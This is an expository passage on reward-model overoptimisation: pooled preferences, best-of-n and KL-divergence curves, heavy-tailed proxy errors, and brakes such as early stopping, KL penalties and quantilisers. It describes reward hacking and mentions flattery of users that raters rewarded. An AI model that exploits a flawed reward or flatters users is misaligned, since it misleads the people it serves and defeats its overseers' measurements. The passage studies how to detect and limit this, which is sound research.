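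Chen and colleagues tested this on image preferences. They created disagreement artificially by applying colour filters to the images and giving two groups of simulated users opposite tastes in filters. When the comparisons depended on the filters, their model predicted 95.2 percent of choices, compared with 75.4 percent for a single shared reward model. On real comparisons of text summaries, adding prototypes made almost no difference, and the model predicted 59.3 percent of choices with one prototype and 59.7 percent with five. They suggest that strict instructions to the people who made the comparisons had removed most of the disagreement.

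These tests show that the model can learn different tastes, but not that it can learn when there is too much of something. The version that Chen and colleagues used for the image tests measures the angle between an output and the ideal, not the distance. That works like a distance if every output has the same magnitude in the learned space. Otherwise, an output further out in the ideal's direction always scores higher, so the score has no peak. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) describes its own version of PAL as a dot product between output and ideal point, which has this weakness unless something else fixes the magnitudes.

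The method also needs more data than a shared reward model does. Developers must record who made each comparison and collect enough comparisons from each person. In simulations, Chen and colleagues found that modelling differences between users could lower accuracy when there were too few comparisons per person.

### Averaging over people who want different amounts

If people's ideal points differ and a single system has to serve everyone, one natural aim is to maximise average welfare. For ideal points a₁, …, aₙ with average ā,

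average of −(x − aᵢ)² = −(x − ā)² − (variance of the aᵢ).

Average welfare therefore has a single peak at the average ideal point, and disagreement lowers the whole curve without moving that peak.

A reward model trained on everyone's pooled comparisons doesn't generally learn this curve, because each comparison counts as one vote regardless of how much the person cares. Suppose half of the people want x = 1 and half want x = 9. Average welfare peaks at 5. But for any two levels between 1 and 9, the first group picks the lower and the second picks the higher, so almost every comparison splits evenly and the pooled score is nearly flat from 1 to 9.

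If 60 percent of people want 9, the higher level wins 60 percent of the votes on every such pair. The pooled score then rises steadily from 1 to 9, although every individual has a peak and average welfare peaks at 5.8. The average loss is 25.6 at x = 9, compared with 15.4 at 5.8. Disagreement between people can thus make a pooled score monotone over the range that judges see, even when the comparisons cover both sides of the average peak and the model can fit a non-monotone score.

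*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports that, under some conditions, the best single policy for different types of user is the one that maximises average reward, but that finding it may require knowing who made each comparison, or at least their user type. Datasets often lack this information.

### What it takes to learn the peak

Good data and a flexible score still depend on judges who can see the decline. Suppose each extra unit of x makes an output look more thorough, and judges credit it with m points of welfare that it doesn't have. They then judge by

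10x − x² + mx,

which peaks at 5 + m/2. If m is 2, the reward model learns a peak at 6, which costs 1 unit of welfare. If m is 10, the apparent peak is at the limit of 10, and the score is monotone over the whole range. More comparisons from the same judges would only confirm the mistake. Judges who answer at once also can't report harm that comes later, as with the flattery that users of GPT-4o rated highly.

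Zhao and colleagues note that human raters tend to favour longer answers, and that some of this preference is legitimate because thorough answers are often more useful. Developers can't separate the legitimate part of the preference from the rest using comparisons alone. They would need other evidence of quality, such as a correctness check or a follow-up survey.

The comparisons must also include outputs past the peak, and this gets harder as optimisation proceeds. Developers usually collect comparisons before optimisation, from outputs the system already produces. If these outputs are all too short or too cautious, the comparisons contain no examples of excessive length or caution. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a corrected reward model on the outputs of a system optimised against it, and tracking other features as well as the one developers meant to correct.

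New comparisons can come from the same outputs. Suppose a reward model trained on levels from 0 to 4 has pushed the system to x = 7. Judges who now compare 7 with 4 will usually choose 4, because welfare is 21 at 7 and 24 at 4. That one comparison puts the ideal below 5.5. Comparisons among levels from 0 to 4 could not have done this, however many were collected.

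## Does optimisation pass the peak, and can it be stopped in time?

A proxy that misses the peak does little damage if the optimiser stops early enough. To check whether it does, researchers usually plot true reward (their best measure of what people want) against *optimisation strength* (how far the optimiser has moved the system from its starting behaviour). Many of these curves rise and then fall. But a fall doesn't prove that the system has overshot an interior optimum in a variable such as steps walked or answer length, because optimisation strength isn't that kind of variable. The optimiser may instead have found outputs that the proxy scores too highly.

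### Two causes of the same curve

*Best-of-n sampling*, one of the simplest optimisers, draws n outputs from the starting system and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Suppose the system's outputs are spread evenly over x from 0 to 8, welfare is 10x − x² as before, and the proxy is x. Average welfare is 18.7 with one draw and 21.6 with three, then falls to 19.4 with ten and 16.5 with a hundred. As n grows, the chosen output overshoots the peak at x = 5 and gets closer to x = 8, even though the proxy measures x perfectly.

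Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example with the same kind of curve but no level to overshoot. A system can produce three outputs:

| Output | Starting probability | Acceptability | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Acceptability is the probability that the output is good enough, and it serves as true reward here. C is the worst output, but it has a feature that the proxy overvalues. The optimiser multiplies each starting probability by exp(λ × proxy score) and rescales the results to add up to 1, so λ is the strength. The formula gives these averages:

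| Strength λ | Share of C | Average proxy score | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 20 | 5% | 0.614 | 0.857 |
| 29 | 7% | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 100 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 200 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| no limit | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

At first the optimiser mostly replaces B with A, which is a real improvement. Once B has almost gone, it can raise the proxy further only by replacing A with C. Beyond an optimisation strength of about 121, the outputs are worse on average than with no optimisation. This would be hard to predict from the starting outputs, where the correlation between proxy and acceptability is about 0.88.

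The two causes need different repairs. In Gans's example, lowering C's score below A's removes the downturn, and acceptability then rises towards 0.9. Correcting individual scores does not fix overshoot, because the proxy already measures x correctly; the score needs a turning point. The distinction is not sharp, since overshoot can also be described as the proxy overrating every output near x = 8. But those errors all depend on one variable, so people who know about it can look for them. To tell the causes apart in practice, one can read the outputs at the strength where true reward starts to fall, and see whether something like length has moved steadily past a sensible level or whether odd, previously rare outputs now dominate.

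### How researchers measure strength

The usual measure of optimisation strength is the *KL divergence* of the optimised system from the starting one. This is the logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability under the optimised system to its probability under the starting one, averaged over the optimised system's outputs. Its unit is the *nat* when the logarithm is natural. In Gans's example, true reward peaks at about 0.6 nats, and a system that always produced C would have a divergence of log 50, or about 3.9 nats.

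For best-of-n, the KL divergence is

log n − (n − 1)/n,

as OpenAI explains. Drawing 64 outputs gives about 3.2 nats and drawing 60,000 gives about 10. Because the divergence grows with the logarithm of n, each doubling adds only about 0.7 nats once n is large. Best-of-n is therefore a weak optimiser, and people who want to go further usually turn to reinforcement learning. In its work on models like GPT-3, on tasks such as summarisation, OpenAI could typically reach about 10 nats with reinforcement learning before the true objective began to fall.

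The same KL divergence can produce different amounts of improvement under different optimisation methods. OpenAI found that best-of-n improved more than reinforcement learning at small KL divergences. A stopping point found for one method therefore doesn't carry over to the other.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton published the best-known curves in 2022, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one reward model as a "gold" judge in place of people, trained other reward models on its judgements, and then optimised a language model against those proxies. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted the gain in gold reward with

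d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are positive numbers estimated from the data. Setting the slope to zero puts the first peak at d = α/(2β) and the second at d = e^(α/β − 1). The first curve is back at its starting value when d is twice its best level, which is four times the best KL divergence. The second gets there at e times the best d, or about 7.4 times the best KL divergence. Larger reward models and more training data made the decline less steep.

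These formulas summarise experiments on language models that are now old, and nobody derived them from a theory of how reward models fail. The formulas have a peak for any positive β, so when the measurements end before the downturn, the location of the peak is an extrapolation.

Another limitation is that the gold judge, which lets researchers measure "true" reward as often as they like, is itself a reward model. If it reflects a human preference for padding or flattery, its score may still be rising after real welfare has started to fall. The curves therefore show how far a proxy can be optimised before another model's score falls, and real welfare could peak earlier.

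### Why the curve turns at a constraint

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* offers a geometric explanation. It describes an agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) by how often the agent takes each action in each state. In these coordinates, every reward is a linear function, and the possible policies form a solid with flat faces. An optimiser that always takes the steepest route up the proxy moves in a straight line until it hits a face, then moves along that face. This change of direction may cause true reward to fall, even if it was rising with the proxy before.

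A flat example with two coordinates shows this. Suppose x and y cannot be negative, x + y is at most 10, and the proxy is 2x + y. From (2, 2), the steepest route reaches the limit at (6, 4) and then follows it to (10, 0). The last two columns give two possible versions of true reward:

| Point | Proxy 2x + y | True reward if it is x + 2y | True reward if it is 3x + 2y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 6 | 6 | 10 |
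| (6, 4) | 16 | 14 | 26 |
| (10, 0) | 20 | 10 | 30 |

If true reward is x + 2y, about 37 degrees from the proxy's direction, it starts to fall at the limit, but if it is 3x + 2y, about 7 degrees away, it never falls. In the first case, stopping at (6, 4) gives a true reward of 14, the most available on this route, but stopping can't reach the best feasible point, (0, 10), where true reward is 20.

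The paper derives a stopping rule from this geometry. People choose an angle θ that they believe is at least as large as the angle between the proxy and true reward. The optimiser stops when the proxy gained per unit of distance drops below sin θ times the proxy's steepest possible rate, because continuing would then lower at least one true reward that θ allows. In the example, the proxy rises by 2.24 per unit of distance on the way to (6, 4) and by 0.71 after it. If θ is 37 degrees, the threshold is about 1.35 and the optimiser stops at (6, 4), but if θ is 8 degrees, the threshold is about 0.31 and it continues.

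Too much caution loses reward. If true reward is 3x + 2y but people can vouch only for an angle of 37 degrees, they stop at 26 and give up the last 4. Using an angle that is too small can be as bad as having no rule, because the optimiser may run all the way to the end.

The researchers tested this on small artificial tasks, such as moving around a grid or through a randomly generated set of states. For each task they drew a true reward at random and built ten proxies that drifted from it towards an unrelated reward. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments. The stopping rule prevented all of these declines, but it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the kind and size of the task.

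The researchers generated their proxies at random and counted any decline, however small, so the 19.3 percent is not an estimate for real proxies. The result does show that a downturn under strong optimisation is neither rare nor inevitable, even within the same family of tasks.

### One peak or several?

Stopping at the first downturn makes sense only if true reward will not recover later. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that sample several outputs and use a proxy to choose among them. It proves that, under certain conditions, average true reward changes direction at most once as optimisation gets stronger. The main condition is that, for any two outputs, stronger optimisation always makes the one with the higher proxy score more likely relative to the other. Best-of-n meets this condition.

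Which shape appears depends on how true reward varies with proxy score at the two ends of the scale:

| Among the lowest-scoring outputs, true reward | Among the highest-scoring outputs, true reward | Effect of more optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| rises | rises | always helps |
| rises | falls | helps, then harms |
| falls | rises | harms, then helps |
| falls | falls | always harms |

The theorem is too general as stated, because it allows any bounded true reward. Suppose true reward is 1 for outputs between the 40th and 70th percentiles of the proxy and for those above the 99th, and 0 for the rest. Average true reward under best-of-n is 0.31 with one draw, 0.35 with two, 0.12 with ten and 0.63 with a hundred, so it rises, falls and rises again. The proof wrongly applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with optimisation strength. For best-of-n, the conclusion holds if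 true reward has a single peak when plotted against proxy percentile.

The second row of the table also needs a caveat. If outputs range evenly from x = 0 to x = 10 and welfare is 10x − x², welfare rises at the bottom of the scale and falls at the top. But average welfare under best-of-n is 16.7 with one or two draws and 15 with three, so extra draws never improve the average. The formula for the average peaks at about 1.4 draws, but best-of-n needs a whole number.

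When there is a single peak, Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune method can locate it using a sample of outputs with both proxy and true scores. It converts the proxy scores to percentiles, then solves for the optimisation strength at which a slight increase would leave average true reward unchanged. For outputs that range from 0 to 8, as in the first example, this gives n ≈ 2.8, which rounds to the correct answer of three draws.

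A softer version of best-of-n draws n outputs and picks one at random, favouring higher scores by an adjustable amount. One test used 60,000 responses to one prompt and a proxy deliberately made wrong only for the 5 percent of responses it scored highest. With about 50 or more draws, the tuned soft version achieved about 10 percent more true reward than ordinary best-of-n.

In a more realistic test, they trained small reward models on the choices of a larger one, and in some runs flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. When true reward rose and then fell, tuning the optimisation strength recovered the peak. When optimising the proxy always lowered true reward, the best choice was not to optimise at all. The larger model's scores served as the true reward, so these results have the same limitation as the 2022 curves.

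### Which errors survive strong selection

Whether selection on a flawed score eventually stops working depends on how often the score has very large errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment*, model the proxy as true quality plus an error and examine what happens as people keep a smaller and smaller top fraction by score.

A simplified case shows the mechanism. Suppose half of all outputs are good, with a quality of 1, and half are bad, with a quality of 0. The proxy adds a random error that has nothing to do with quality, and people keep only outputs whose proxy score clears some bar. The table gives the share of good outputs among those they keep, for three kinds of error:

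| Bar | Normal errors | Exponential errors | Power-law errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 89% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 66% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 58% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

The normal errors have a standard deviation of 1. An exponential error exceeds x with probability e^−x, and for x ≥ 1 a power-law error exceeds x with probability 1/x³.

To clear a bar of 10, a good output needs an error of at least 9 and a bad one needs an error of at least 10. With normal errors, an error of at least 10 is about 15,000 times rarer than one of at least 9, so nearly everything that clears the bar is good. With power-law errors it is only 1.4 times rarer, so clearing the bar depends mostly on luck and hardly on quality. Normal errors are *light-tailed*, which means extreme values are very rare. Power-law errors are *heavy-tailed* and produce a curve that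 rises, falls and ends where it began.

With exponential errors, the ratio is 2.7 at every bar above 1, so a higher bar raises the proxy while true quality stays flat. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a case where true reward also stays flat as the proxy climbs. In such cases there is no peak to pass, so further optimisation wastes effort but does no harm.

True quality can have heavy tails too, with a few outputs vastly better than the rest. If such outputs are more common than equally large errors, selecting on the proxy picks out these outputs and works very well. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* reaches the same conclusion and adds that, if errors are independent of quality, selecting on the proxy never does worse on average than choosing at random.

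That protection disappears when errors depend on quality. Suppose the good outputs in the example have normal errors and the bad ones have power-law errors. At a bar of 2, about 56 percent of the outputs that clear it are good, compared with 50 percent with no bar. At a bar of 10, almost all of them are bad. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that with errors of this kind the average true score can fall without limit, even if the proxy is right on average at every level of quality. The post explains that a link between error and quality is plausible when people rate plans, because complicated plans tend to have larger effects and are harder to evaluate. Some links work the other way; for example, a formal proof is easy to check however good it is.

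The correlation between a proxy and the goal is weak evidence about whether optimisation will pass the peak or can be stopped in time. For some heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough rule of thumb for how selective people should be. With a correlation of 0.9, they should keep about the top half, and with 0.99, about the top 14 percent. Keeping only the top 1 percent would require a correlation of 0.99995. But in one of their cases, where quality also follows a power law, the harm begins only at far stricter selection.

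They also simulate a recommender that learns what a user likes while its recommendations change her tastes. The designers choose among 100,000 settings of the recommender using a test that underestimates how easily her tastes shift. Test scores and true scores correlate at 0.8, but the setting with the best test score has a true score of 986, while another setting has a true score of 56,539. The scoring rule exaggerates the gap, because one almost perfect recommendation can earn more than 99 ordinary ones together. But heavy tails also arise this way, with a few extreme cases dominating the total.

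One remedy is to combine several proxies. A reader of the post suggests that averaging enough independent evaluations would smooth out heavy tails, but doubts that human ratings are ever independent enough. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that a plain average of a few measures is still as heavy-tailed as the worst of them. They recommend statistical methods that resist extreme values. The median is one example, since a single extreme score can't move it far.

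Light-tailed errors do not prevent overshoot. Following a step counter that makes no errors still leads past the best amount of walking. The gap between proxy and welfare is then systematic, and it grows steadily as x moves beyond the peak. Showing that a reward model's errors are light-tailed and unrelated to quality deals with outputs like C, but it does not establish whether people can have too much of what the score rewards.

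### Optimisers that cannot go far enough

An optimiser may also stop before the peak because it isn't capable of going further, which is the hopeful case in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. In the first worked example, the system starts at x = 2, and any limit on x between 2 and 8 leaves people better off than before. The limit doesn't have to be exact, but choosing it on purpose requires knowing roughly where the peak is.

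Best-of-n with a modest number of draws limits optimisation even if nobody intends it to, because a very rare output seldom appears among the draws. In Gans's example, four draws include C less than 8 percent of the time, but a hundred draws include it 87 percent of the time, so this protection lasts only while the optimiser is weak.

### What each brake needs to know

People who can't count on the optimiser being too weak to pass the peak can restrain it deliberately. One option is *early stopping*, which halts the optimiser at a chosen strength. Another is a *KL penalty*, which lowers the score as the system moves away from the starting system. A third is a *quantiliser*, which picks at random from the top fraction q of the starting system's outputs, ranked by the proxy, instead of taking the very best.

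Early stopping requires the most information about true welfare. HedgeTune needs true scores for a sample of outputs, and the geometric rule needs a reliable limit on the angle. If this information is right, people stop at the best point on the optimiser's path. But they will unknowingly stop too late if the judge who supplies the true scores can't see the harm.

A KL penalty can be applied without true scores, but someone has to choose its weight. Gans's table shows the results of such a penalty, with a weight of 1/λ. The best weight there is about 0.034, which can't be worked out from the proxy scores. The penalty is also sensitive to the scale of the proxy. Doubling every score makes no difference without a penalty, but with one it has the same effect as doubling λ. The weight that was best before would then give a strength of 58 and an average acceptability of 0.842 instead of 0.862.

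Heavy-tailed errors also weaken the KL penalty, because it depends on the average change in behaviour. With the power-law errors described earlier, an error above 1,000 has a probability of one in a billion. A system that moves 1 percent of its outputs into that range raises its average proxy score by at least 10, but adds only about 0.15 nats of KL divergence. The other 99 percent of outputs stay the same, so the proxy score rises sharply while true reward barely changes. Khalaf and colleagues cite a result that training with a KL penalty can still fail when errors are heavy-tailed.

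A quantiliser samples from the top fraction q of a starting system's outputs, as ranked by the proxy, so no output becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. If one in 10,000 starting outputs is disastrous, a quantiliser that uses the top 10 percent produces a disaster at most once in 1,000 outputs, however highly the proxy rates disasters. Best-of-n has a similar guarantee, with n in place of 1/q. The guarantee depends on the starting system being safe enough, which people can check without knowing where welfare peaks.

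The result still depends on the fraction chosen. In Gans's example, drawing from the top 51 percent gives an average acceptability of 0.88, better than any setting of the penalty. The top 10 percent gives 0.80, and the top 2 percent contains only C. Selection can also still overshoot when many of the starting outputs have too much of something. If levels are spread evenly from 0 to 8, the top half by x has an average welfare of 22.7, but the top tenth averages only 18.2, slightly less than the 18.7 of unselected outputs.

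| Brake | What people must know about true welfare | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping by measurement | True scores for a sample of outputs | Harm that the judge misses or sees late |
| Early stopping by angle | How far the proxy's direction can be from the true one | Gives up much of the gain, or fails if the angle is too small |
| KL penalty | Roughly where the peak is, to set the weight | Heavy-tailed errors and changes in the proxy's scale |
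| Quantiliser | That the starting outputs are safe enough | Overshoot among common outputs |

None of these methods locates the peak. The quantiliser comes closest to working without that information, because it guarantees only a limit on harm. But choosing the fraction that does the most good requires the same measurements as choosing when to stop.

### Noticing the downturn

For best-of-n, those measurements can take fairly little work, because a method described by OpenAI estimates the curve for many values of n from a single set of outputs. Suppose judges have given true scores to four outputs, and we want the average true score for best-of-2. The four outputs form six possible pairs. Best-of-2 picks the output with the highest proxy score in three of those pairs, the next in two, the third in one and the last in none. We therefore weight the true scores by 3/6, 2/6, 1/6 and 0 and add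 them up to get the estimate. Other weights give the estimates for other values of n.

A serious decline is much easier to detect than a slight one. Suppose judges in Gans's example mark each output as acceptable or not. They need about 190 ratings at each strength to show, with a difference of two standard errors, that a strength of 100 is worse than a strength of 29. To show that 50 is worse than 29, they need about 6,900 ratings at each strength, because acceptability differs by only 0.012. People can therefore expect to overshoot a little before they notice, but the loss at that stage is small.

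Delay is harder to deal with. If the optimiser raises x by one unit a month and reliable welfare data arrive two months late, x will be at least two units past the peak before anyone knows it, and welfare will have fallen by at least 4. At a quarter of that speed, the overshoot is half a unit and the loss is 0.25. Halving the speed reduces this loss as much as halving the delay, and is often easier.

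The harm from noticing a downturn late also depends on whether people can undo the optimisation. Best-of-n leaves the starting system intact, so they can draw fewer samples, but training changes the system, so they can return to an earlier version only if they kept one. Gans favours selection at the time of use when goals may change and drawing several outputs is feasible, and a heavier KL penalty when training is the only practical option. Neither helps once an output has had irreversible effects, so in such cases people have to set the limit before they see a downturn.
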